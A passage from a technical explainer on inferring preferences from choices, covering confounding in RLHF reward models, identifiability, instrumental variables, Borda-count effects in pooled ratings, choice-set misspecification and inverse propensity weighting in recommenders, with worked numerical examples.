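0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

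If the company had assigned technical prompts to users at random, the share would have been:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35

The majority preference reverses when prompts are randomly assigned. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the users' own prompts gives the detailed answer a reward 1.1 higher than the brief one, while a model fitted to the randomly assigned prompts gives it a reward 0.6 lower. The company could choose at random which answer appears first, or even generate each pair at random, and this would not change the result, because the confounding comes from who wrote the prompt.

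The 75% figure is right if the company wants to please the people who ask technical questions now, and assigning prompts at random would give it a worse one. The error comes from treating the figure as what users in general want. This could matter if the company puts the chatbot in a product for beginners, or if ordinary users begin asking the technical questions they used to take to an expert. The reward model would then favour the detailed answer, which most of the new users don't want.

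In terms of Rubin's result, the missing data are mostly ordinary users' judgements of technical answers. These judgements are missing at random if the record shows which users are experts and the ordinary users who write technical prompts are typical of those who don't. They are not missing at random if the record contains only prompts, answers and votes.

The company's own systems can cause confounding too. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that sends each prompt to one of several models. If it sends the harder prompts to the larger model, that model can get worse ratings because its questions were harder. There is more hope of correcting for this than in the case with the experts, because the prompt is in the record and its difficulty may be visible there.

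Instructions to raters can have the same effect. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a widely used collection of comparisons released by Anthropic. Raters had to prefer helpful and honest answers in one part of the collection, and answers that didn't go along with harmful requests in the other. When developers combine the two parts without recording which instruction applied, a reward model has to infer the instruction from the kind of prompt. It may do this well on similar data but fail when somebody who wants help asks a question that resembles the prompts in the second part. Researchers studying confounding between users' aims and their prompts found that ordinary reward models can fail in this way, and that models designed to account for the causal structure can be more robust.

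### Features that always occur together

Positivity can't hold literally for text, because almost every prompt is new, so almost every pair of answers a reward model will have to score had no real chance of appearing in its training data. The causal approach deals with this by assuming that people respond to a limited number of *latent features*, such as accuracy, length and politeness, which nobody records directly and the reward model has to infer from the text. Positivity then has to hold only for combinations of these features. A new answer about beekeeping is not a problem if the training data contained answers that were equally accurate, long and polite.

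But some combinations may be missing as well. Suppose that in every training pair one answer is both longer and more accurate than the other, and raters choose it 73% of the time. The reward difference between the answers is about 1, and it is the sum of a reward for length and a reward for accuracy. The comparisons determine the sum, but not how to divide it:

| Reward for length | Reward for accuracy | Longer, more accurate answer beats shorter, less accurate one | Longer, less accurate answer beats shorter, more accurate one |
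|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | −2 | 73% | 99% |

All three reward functions fit the training data equally well, even the last one, which penalizes accuracy. This is a failure of *identifiability*, since even unlimited data of this kind would not determine which one is right. It can do practical harm in RLHF. If the reward model has learned to reward length, the language model can learn to write long answers with mistakes, a combination the raters never saw.

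In principle, a few pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate would separate the effects of length and accuracy. But if only one pair in a thousand is like this, the estimate will depend on very few judgements. The developer also has to guess which features to separate. If raters are responding to a confident tone that always accompanies accuracy, varying the length of the answers won't reveal it.

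### Adjusting for the user

If the company knows which users are experts, it can correct the 75% by estimating preferences separately for experts and other users, then weighting each estimate by the group's share of all users. This gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 35%, the same as random assignment. (Reweighting each comparison by how likely it was to enter the record gives the same result here.)

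The correction makes the estimate less precise. Of 1,000 technical comparisons, 900 come from experts and only 100 from the ordinary users who make up 90% of the population. If the comparisons are independent, the uncorrected 75% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, while the corrected 35% has one of about 8. With no comparisons from ordinary users, positivity would fail, because there would be no data from them to weight.

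Adjustment also assumes that the record includes every factor that affects both what people judge and how they judge it. Recording expertise may not be enough, because an ordinary user who writes technical prompts may be a student who wants to learn the subject, and may like detail more than ordinary users who never ask such questions. Recording more about users makes the assumption more plausible but divides the data into smaller groups, some of which may be nearly empty. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues consider it an open question whether, for routers, the prompt and the logged context are enough for this kind of adjustment.

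### Using an instrument

When a confounder was not recorded, researchers can sometimes use an *instrumental variable* instead. *A Survey of Learning Causality with Data* (2018) defines this as a variable that is related to the treatment but unrelated to the outcome once the treatment is fixed.

Suppose a chatbot has a switch for detailed answers. Among users who turn it on, 80% are satisfied, compared with 50% of users who leave it off. Some of this 30-percentage-point gap may exist because the users who turn it on are experts who are easier to satisfy. The company now shows a random half of its users a banner suggesting the switch. In that half, 50% turn it on and 59% are satisfied, compared with 20% and 56% in the other half. The banner raised use of the switch by 30 points and satisfaction by 3 points, so the company can estimate the effect of detailed answers as 3 / 30, or 10 percentage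 points, without knowing which users are experts.

The calculation assumes that the banner affects satisfaction only through the switch. If users find banners irritating, the estimate will be too low. If the banner put nobody off using the switch, the estimate describes only the people it persuaded to use it. To apply the 10 points to everyone, the company would have to assume that detailed answers have the same effect on every user, which is one of the assumptions in the survey's worked example. That assumption would be odd here, because the problem arose from experts and other users wanting different things.

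Good instruments are hard to find without an experiment. *A Survey of Learning Causality with Data* gives a restaurant example in which the instrument is whether a customer submits a review, which is assumed to be random. But customers may be more likely to review a very good or very bad meal, which would break the assumption. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* describes a similar difficulty with chatbots, where users are more likely to react to some answers than to others. In *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) extended instruments to long sequences of decisions, where each action can affect the next situation, and tested their method on data from a large short-video platform. The method uses records made under an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would perform, but it still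 needs a valid instrument.

### Asking how wrong the assumption would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* starts by accepting that some confounding may remain, then calculates how much of it would overturn the conclusion. Return to the experts, and suppose that only a fifth of ordinary users ever write technical prompts. These users prefer the detailed answer 30% of the time. Nobody knows what the other four-fifths, who make up 72% of all users, would prefer. If q is the unknown share of them who would prefer the detailed answer, the overall share is:

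0.10 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.72 × q = 0.134 + 0.72q

Without an assumption about q, the overall share could be anything from 13% to 85%. Statisticians call this *partial identification*, because the data narrow the range but don't determine a single number. If the company assumes that the silent users are within 10 percentage points of the ordinary users who write technical prompts, then q is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the overall share is between 28% and 42%. The brief answer wins across that range. The detailed answer would win a majority only if q were above 0.51, which would mean that the silent users like detail far more than the ordinary users whose judgements were recorded.

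The limit of 10 points is an assumption about people who never voted, so it needs support from other evidence, such as a small survey of those users. In their overview of causal methods, Frauen and colleagues say that adapting sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of language models remains a largely open problem.

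## How can the data-generating process be built into preference learning?

An analyst who wants to account for a person's options, beliefs and reasons for acting has to include them in the choice model.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common scheme for doing this, with robots in mind. It treats everything a person does around the robot as a choice. For each kind of behaviour the analyst specifies the choice set and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to an outcome. The map is necessary because a reward function scores outcomes, and a shove to a robot's arm is not an outcome. The path that the arm takes after the shove is. The probability of choosing option c is then:

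P(c) = e^(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ(c) is the outcome that c leads to, r is the reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. β is the person's *sensitivity* to reward. When β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

| Behaviour | Choice set | Outcome of each option |
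|---|---|---|
| Comparing two paths | The two paths shown | The path itself |
| Demonstrating a path | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Correcting the robot by pushing its arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The robot stops where it is, or finishes its planned path |

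Jeon and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. If a person compares two paths to the same goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, their choice is evidence that they want the robot to stay off the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. If they demonstrate the path that avoids the rug, this is also evidence that they want the robot to reach the goal, because they could have demonstrated a path that ended somewhere else. If they push the robot onto that path, the push is evidence only about the rug, because every path they could have produced by pushing would still end at the goal.

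The scheme is a way to specify models, so no single experiment tests it. It assumes that people come close to maximising the reward function and that their mistakes are random. It also needs the right choice set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong one for a demonstration can make the inference worse.

### A diner's choice

A diner eats at restaurant B, which is next door to restaurant A. Before seeing this, an analyst thought she was equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose her favourite has a reward one unit higher than the other and her sensitivity is 2. She then goes to B with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, if she prefers B, and with probability 0.12 if she prefers A. The analyst should therefore be 88% confident that she prefers B.

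Now suppose there was a 60% chance that she believed A was closed, whichever restaurant she prefers. Somebody who believes that has only B to choose from and is certain to go there. Her visit to B then has these probabilities:

- If she prefers B: 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.95
- If she prefers A: 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.65

The probability that she prefers B is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.65), or about 0.60. The visit also raises the probability that she thought A was closed from 0.60 to 0.75, or to 0.93 if she prefers A.

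Repeat visits don't help if her belief about whether A is open doesn't change. If she goes to B five times running and never checks on A, the probability that she prefers B falls from 0.60 to 0.58, because somebody who knew that both were open might well have gone to A at least once. Observing her on one evening when she can see that A is open would be more useful. If she still goes to B, the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.92.

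### Inferring beliefs and biases together with preferences

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to people who may have false beliefs and may also plan badly. It modelled bad planning as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of the bias. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30 they change their mind and take the $100.

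The method describes a possible person by their reward function, their beliefs about the world, how randomly they act, how strongly they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. A program works out how such a person would plan and how likely they would be to take each observed action. It repeats this for a large grid of possible people and applies Bayes' rule across the grid. This gives a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, so the analyst can see which explanations remain plausible.

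In one example, Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. A model that assumes she has no biases has to treat her route as a random error. The joint model offers a better explanation, that she prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. On this explanation, she must value the café more than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the shop.

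The researchers tested the method by comparing its conclusions with human judgements. In one experiment, 50 people saw somebody choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, on routes that suggested temptation. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. A model that left out the bias concluded that the person preferred doughnuts.

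This is modest support. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. The person eating the doughnuts was also imaginary, so there was no true preference to check either answer against. Still, many participants, like Hu and colleagues' preschoolers, did not just count choices.

The method assumes that its list of possible biases includes the ones that matter. If a diner never noticed the café, for example, the method would also need a model of attention. The conclusions also depend on the starting probabilities. When Evans and colleagues gave very random behaviour a lower starting probability, the 59% figure rose.

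### Acting and teaching

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act to help it learn. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person *literal* if they simply pursue their goal, and *pedagogic* if they choose actions that will teach the machine what the goal is.

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is not allowed, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If it assumes the person is literal, it should now put the probability that grass is forbidden at two-thirds. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it should be certain that grass is forbidden, but that certainty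 is unjustified if the person was just walking home.

Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer when nobody knows what the person is doing. They proved a ranking that holds for any task in which the person and the robot have the same aim. The best result comes from a teacher and a robot that expects one, and the others follow in this order:

1. A teacher and a robot that expects a literal person.
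2. A literal person and a robot that expects a literal person.
3. A literal person and a robot that expects a teacher.

The proof starts from the fact that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, so replacing it with the other robot can't improve the result. This puts a teacher with a robot that expects a teacher at the top, and a literal person with that same robot at the bottom. In between, when the robot expects a literal person, a teacher gets at least as good a result as a literal person would, because that is what it means to teach successfully. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person therefore never does worse than the opposite mistake. This assumes that people who try to teach are no worse at it than people who don't.

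To test this, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles. Stepping on some colours lost them points, and a learner had to work out which colours those were. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them. As the proof predicts, mistaking a literal person for a teacher produced worse inferences than mistaking a teacher for a literal person. But even with participants who were trying to teach, the program that assumed teaching did no better than the literal one and scored slightly lower.

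Part of the reason is that people differ. The teaching model fit better for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations, this mixture reduced the accuracy of the program that expected teaching by about ten percentage points and hardly affected the literal program. The program that expected teaching was still ahead in these simulations, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

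They then gave the program a model that predicted the participants' behaviour better, and its inferences did not improve. They proved that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring the preferences behind them. Their proof uses a small invented dataset in which one group is twice as large as the other, but the learner's starting probabilities treat them as equally common. The less accurate model of behaviour happens to compensate for that mistake. With the correct starting probabilities, the better predictor would also give the better inferences in this dataset. An analyst therefore can't choose between models of behaviour by their predictive accuracy unless the starting probabilities are sound.

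### Raters who differ for reasons nobody recorded

The methods described so far model one person at a time. RLHF usually pools judgements from many raters, who may differ in taste, expertise or the instructions they followed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call such factors *hidden context* when they affect the judgements but are missing from the data. In 2023 they proved that a single reward function fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

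An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers, added up over those answers. To see why it appears, suppose the developers collect the same number of comparisons for every pair. When a Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as it can, the number of wins it predicts for each answer equals the number that answer really had:

Σ (share preferring i to j) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

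Both sums run over every other answer j. The left side is the Borda count of answer i. The right side is larger for answers with higher rewards, because a higher reward means a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent. The rewards must therefore rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

This order can surprise a developer who expects the majority's favourite to win. Say that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

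| Answer | Share of raters preferring it, against each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 1.2 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 1.4 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.4 |

A majority of raters prefers A to either of the others, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters will prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the developers had left out C, A would have received a higher reward than B. The developers' choice of answers to compare therefore affects whether the language model learns to produce A or B, even when the raters' preferences stay the same.

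The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer one response to another, because their votes don't record it. If the 40% found A dangerous and the 60% found it only slightly better written, averaging the raters' own reward functions could put A last.

The researchers' remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer. Developers can then train the language model to avoid answers whose range includes very low scores, even if their average is good. In tests on Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the method detected hidden context and made the resulting chatbots less vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training.

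The method doesn't require information about who the raters were, but it has to estimate the range from votes alone. An even split between two answers could come from indifferent raters or from two opposed camps. Only comparisons with other answers can help distinguish these cases, so the estimated range depends on which comparisons the developers collected and on the assumed shape of the range.

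### Experts who reverse their answers

If the record shows which rater gave each answer, an analyst can also estimate how far to rely on each rater. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives every rater a trust score that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. When one option's reward is 1 higher than the other's, a rater with a trust score of 1 picks it 73% of the time. A rater with a score of 0 picks it half the time, so their answers carry no information. A rater with a score of −1 picks it 27% of the time, so reversing their answers makes them as useful as those of a rater with a score of 1.

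The program learns the trust scores and the reward function together. Reversing the reward function and every trust score leaves all the predicted answers the same, so no amount of this kind of data can show whether most experts correctly favour a good outcome or mistakenly favour a bad one.

Hosseini and colleagues settle the question by assuming that reliable experts outnumber those who reverse their answers. The program starts with equal trust in all experts and equal reward for all outcomes. Its first adjustments to the reward function follow the majority, and the trust scores of the experts who disagree then fall below zero.

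In simulations with three reliable experts and one who reversed every preference, this method found the correct reward function in all 200 runs. It failed in all 200 runs when only one expert was reliable and the other three reversed every preference. Even with the reliable majority, it succeeded in only 36% of runs when it started from a large random reward function.

The researchers then trained simulated robots. When the task was to sweep an object into a target and one expert in four reversed their answers, the robots succeeded about 85% of the time. With a standard method that weights every expert equally, they hardly ever succeeded. An expert who reversed their answers only some of the time was less useful than one who always did, and the program learned to give that expert little weight.

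The experts were all simulated and shared one underlying reward function, so every disagreement was an error or a reversal. A real rater who consistently prefers brief answers may look just like one who prefers detailed answers but marks the wrong box. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override such a minority by inverting its legitimate preferences. Before using a negative trust score, a developer needs some reason other than disagreement to think the rater's answers are reversed.

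### Choices made with the future in mind

Researchers who simulate their experts know the true reward function, so they can check the inferred one against it. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally controlled the process that generates their data, while economists mostly work from records of choices they did not arrange. To infer preferences from a series of such choices, economists mainly use *dynamic discrete choice*, which treats each choice as a step in a plan.

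Suppose restaurant B gives our diner a loyalty card, and one more visit will earn her a free meal. She gets 1 unit more pleasure from dinner at A, but the free meal is worth 1.8 units to her today. B is therefore 0.8 units better overall, and with a sensitivity of 1 she goes there 69% of the time. An analyst who ignores the card will conclude that she prefers dinner at B by 0.8 units. If the restaurant cancels the scheme, this analyst will still expect her at B 69% of the time, while one who modelled the card will correctly expect 27%.

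Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general model. The value of taking action a in situation s is:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected value of what follows, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching situation s′, V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and choosing well from then on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The probability of each action follows the same formula as before, with Q in place of the reward. As in inverse reinforcement learning, a program then adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

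Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning produces almost the same formulas, but Rawat and Rust point out that the two fields explain randomness differently. In the economists' model, the diner always picks what is best for her, but her choices look random because the analyst can't see everything that affects them, such as a craving or a sore foot. In some machine learning versions, she makes mistakes. The data may fit both accounts equally well, but how somebody should choose on her behalf depends on which is right. If she had a reason for each visit to her less favoured restaurant, a helper who always booked the other one would make her worse off.

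The model needs strong assumptions because many combinations of rewards, beliefs and discounting produce the same behaviour. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, there are twenty rewards to infer, but the observed choices provide only ten independent probabilities. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every situation, take the discount factor as known, and assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. For example, a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. If the fixed reward is wrong, the model can fit past choices perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

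The most convincing tests therefore check whether a model can predict behaviour when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. This is better evidence for a model than a close fit to past choices, though it covers only the kind of change made in the experiment.

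In professional tennis, researchers can drop the assumption of rational expectations because they can reasonably treat the rewards as known. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that servers want to win the game and infers their beliefs from where they aim. These beliefs are about how likely a serve to the left, to the right or at the receiver's body is to land in, and how likely the server is then to win the point. A server who is trying to win and mixes the three directions should believe they are about equally good, since otherwise the server would keep choosing the best one.

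Point outcomes showed that serve directions were often not equally good. Anderson and colleagues calculated that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions better. This calculation holds Djokovic's play fixed, although he would eventually adapt. They concluded that servers chose poorly mainly because they misjudged the players' strengths and weaknesses, since their choices were close to the best possible given the beliefs the model attributed to them.

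Those beliefs depend on how far ahead the servers plan, which the researchers could not observe either. They fitted three models, in which servers consider only the current serve, the whole current point or the whole game. The whole-game model could explain Nadal's serves to Roger Federer only if Nadal held beliefs under which he would win 64% of his service games, when he actually won 79%. The models with shorter horizons required much less pessimistic beliefs. The whole-game model fitted best for only one of the ten server-receiver pairs that the researchers studied most closely.

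Treating the reward as known is also an assumption. If servers also vary their serve direction to stay unpredictable in later games, some of what looks like a mistaken belief is part of a longer plan.

Machine learning researchers have used the same idea to prepare for cases where the reward is unknown. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes a method by Reddy and colleagues that uses an expert's behaviour on several tasks with known rewards to infer how the expert misunderstands the environment. It then uses that misunderstanding to infer the expert's reward function on a new task. For the diner, this would mean watching her on errands whose purpose is obvious, to learn which opening hours she gets wrong, before drawing conclusions from where she eats. This works only if she has the same mistaken beliefs when she chooses a restaurant.

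## What can choices reveal about options that were not offered?

A choice is evidence that someone preferred what they took to the other available options, so its meaning depends on what those options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and doesn't mind paying more for fewer peanuts.

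If the flashy pack was the only one the shopper saw, buying it is no evidence that they prefer it, as with Squirrel's box of red discs. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the shopper preferring the flashy pack by 1 unit of reward and preferring the plain pack by 1. If it wrongly assumes that they compared both, it will assign a 73% probability to a preference for the flashy pack after one purchase, and more than 99% after five.

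### Wrong assumptions about the choice set

Sometimes the mistake is easy to spot, because the person picks something the robot thought was impossible. Freedman and colleagues studied the harder cases, where the chosen option is in both the real choice set and the one the robot assumes. In their simulations, a person demonstrated the best path available to them across a small grid containing lava, and a robot inferred how much the person minded lava and long journeys. The researchers then measured *regret*, which is how much worse the robot's own path was than it would have been with the right choice set. In this table, the "best option" is the best one in either set:

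| The choice set the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

A negative number means that the mistake helped. The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one kind of mistake into the other. The person picks the same option from either set, so whatever the robot loses in one case it gains in the reverse case. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero whenever each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse, but any single mistake of this kind can still do harm.

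The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. Suppose roadworks have closed a commuter's 30-minute and 40-minute roads, leaving one that takes 50 minutes and one that takes 60. She takes the 50-minute road. An analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that each extra ten minutes lowers her reward by 1 or raises it by 1. If the analyst knows which roads were open, the probability that she likes long drives falls to 27%. If the analyst thinks all four were open, it rises to 73%. If the analyst thinks only the 30-, 40- and 50-minute roads were open, it rises to 88%, because she seems to have picked the longest drive available. In the simulations, one robot similarly concluded that the person wanted a long path with a lot of lava.

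Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That seems sensible, but it can lead to a different kind of mistake, as it did with the peanut shopper. The robot assumed the shopper had an option that wasn't available, and that option was the better one. This kind of mistake is in the row with an average regret of 0.23. The averages deserve little weight, because they come from 24 cases of each kind, with mostly random choice sets, and the 2.06 depends on a few extreme cases. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake.

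### What recommenders show

On a film or music service, a program called a recommender picks most of what each user sees, based on what it predicts they will like. The service therefore has many ratings of horror films from people who love horror and few from anyone else. This distortion, called *exposure bias*, arises because users are more likely to see some items than others.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, treat the missing ratings like the unobserved outcomes in a drug trial. Their solution is *inverse propensity weighting*. A rating's *propensity* is the probability that it would enter the record, and the method divides each recorded rating by its propensity:

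estimated average = (1/N) × Σ y_i / p_i

Here N is the number of users, y_i is the rating user i would give the film, and p_i is the propensity of that rating, meaning the probability that it enters the record. The sum runs over the recorded ratings. Each recorded rating adds y_i / p_i to the sum, so user i's average contribution is p_i × y_i / p_i = y_i, the same as if every user had rated the film.

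Suppose a service has 1,000 users. A horror film would get five stars from the 200 who love horror and one star from the other 800, for a true average of 1.8. The service shows the film to 90% of the horror fans and 5% of the others, and everyone who sees it rates it. The record then contains about 180 five-star ratings and 40 one-star ratings, with an average of 4.3. With weighting, each fan's rating counts as 1 / 0.9, or 1.11 ratings, and each of the others counts as 1 / 0.05, or 20:

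(180 × 5 / 0.9 + 40 × 1 / 0.05) / 1,000 = (1,000 + 800) / 1,000 = 1.8

If the service instead never shows the film to the 800, their propensity is zero and there are no ratings from them to weight. The formula gives 1,000 / 1,000, or 1.0, because it in effect counts each missing rating as zero stars. Another version of the method, which divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of users, gives 5.0. Neither answer depends on what the 800 think of the film. If their opinions could be anything from one star to five, the true average could be anything from 1.8 to 5. This is a failure of positivity, and more ratings from horror fans would not fix it.

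Very small propensities cause a milder problem. If the service showed the film to 0.5% of the 800, it would get four ratings on average, each standing for 200 people. One rating more or fewer would move the estimate by 0.2 stars.

The propensities also have to be roughly right. If the service showed the film to 5% of the 800 but uses 10% in the calculation, the estimate falls to 1.4. A service that chooses at random what to show can record the exact probabilities, but it has to estimate them when users find films for themselves. Schnabel and colleagues argue that imperfect estimates can still help, as long as they are better than assuming every rating was equally likely to be recorded.

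The researchers tested the weighting on ratings that users of Yahoo's music service gave to songs they had picked for themselves. They checked the predictions against a separate set in which 5,400 users each rated ten randomly chosen songs. Weighting reduced the average error from 1.15 stars to 0.81. In a smaller test, 290 people shopped for a coat in a simulated online store, and weighting reduced the error from 0.92 to 0.86. For the songs, the researchers used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities, which a service with no random ratings could not do.

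Weighting by whether a user saw an item also does not account for the other items shown beside it. A mediocre video will get more clicks among dull ones than among good ones. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) reports that uneven exposure or uneven competition can change the preferences a model infers. Earlier work found that models that score each item separately are more vulnerable to exposure bias than models of the choice among everything on the screen.

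### How corrections have fared on real records

Search engines have a similar problem, since people click on results near the top partly because they are near the top. Suppose result A always appears first and gets clicks from 50% of users, while result B always appears second and gets clicks from 27%. The log odds of a click are 0 for A and about −1 for B. That difference could come entirely from relevance or entirely from position, and the clicks fit both explanations. Swapping the results for some users would distinguish them, because B would get 50% in first place if position explained the whole difference and 27% if relevance did.

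Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out how much a search engine must swap results between positions for a common type of click model. The positions must be linked, for instance by one result that appears both first and second and another that appears both second and third, but not every result has to appear in every position. Similar results in different positions can also link them approximately. The researchers also found, using theory and simulations, that putting good results first causes no bias if the model describes users' clicking correctly, but can make the model's errors larger if it doesn't.

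Results on real search records have been disappointing. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, used records from the Chinese search engine Baidu, where position had a strong effect on clicks according to several estimation methods. They trained ranking programs on the clicks, with and without corrections, and compared the rankings with experts' relevance judgements for about 7,000 searches. The corrections consistently improved predictions of what users would click, but they hardly improved the rankings and sometimes made them worse.

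Correction did the most damage when the researchers trained language models from scratch. On a score that rewards putting relevant results near the top, a simple model got 7.25 without correction and 6.30 with inverse propensity weighting, which is lower than the score of about 6.7 for a random order. The best of the six models scored 8.48 and used no correction.

It is hard to tell from this how well the corrections recovered what users wanted. The experts may have disagreed with users about which results were useful. They also judged documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates for each search, while the programs had learned from clicks on the top ten. Weighting can't supply clicks on documents users never saw. The researchers corrected only for position, although other things on the page also affect clicks.

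Tests on recommendation records also give mixed results. In KuaiRand, a dataset from a short-video app, the app showed some videos at random. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) reports that models with weighting or similar corrections did better than uncorrected models on these randomly shown videos. But *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) finds that the usual way of scoring recommenders on a random sample of items can give different results from a test on all the items, and questions earlier conclusions about which corrections work.

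Weighting is more likely to work when the company randomises on purpose. Netflix picks an image and a short preview clip to advertise each title to each member. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* that the company picks among the candidates at random for a small share of its traffic and records the exact probabilities. It uses weighting to estimate how well a new selection program would do, then runs an *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen groups of members get different programs.

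For previews, weighting predicted that two new programs would beat the old one by 0.33% and 0.38%, and the A/B test ranked all three in the same order. The order of the two new ones means little, because their gains in viewing were nearly equal, at 0.187% and 0.193%. For images, weighting predicted gains of 1.1%, 2.2% and 5.7% from three new programs on one of the five image formats, with smaller changes or slight losses on most of the others. In the A/B test, only the third program had a detectable effect, raising Netflix's main measure by 0.13%.

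So weighting found the best image program but was a poor guide to whether the other two would help at all. This fits with *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026), which says that such estimates are far less accurate than A/B tests and that companies mostly use them to screen candidates beforehand. Even Netflix's random traffic covers only images that somebody has made, so it can't show that members would have preferred a picture that isn't among the candidate images.

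### Products that buyers don't consider

A recommender's owner can look up what each user was shown, but economists who study shopping often know only what a shop stocked, not which products a buyer thought about. They call the products a buyer compares the *consideration set*. In a simple model, a buyer notices each product with some fixed probability, independently of the others, and buys the best one she notices.

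Suppose that 54% of the people who visit the peanut shelf buy the flashy pack, 40% buy the plain pack and 6% buy nothing. If everyone has the same preference, two quite different accounts give these figures:

| | Everyone prefers the plain pack | Everyone prefers the flashy pack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing the flashy pack | 90% | 54% |
| Chance of noticing the plain pack | 40% | 87% |
| Buy the flashy pack | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | 54% |
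| Buy the plain pack | 40% | 0.87 × 0.46 = 40% |
| Buy the flashy pack if the plain one is sold out | 90% | 54% |

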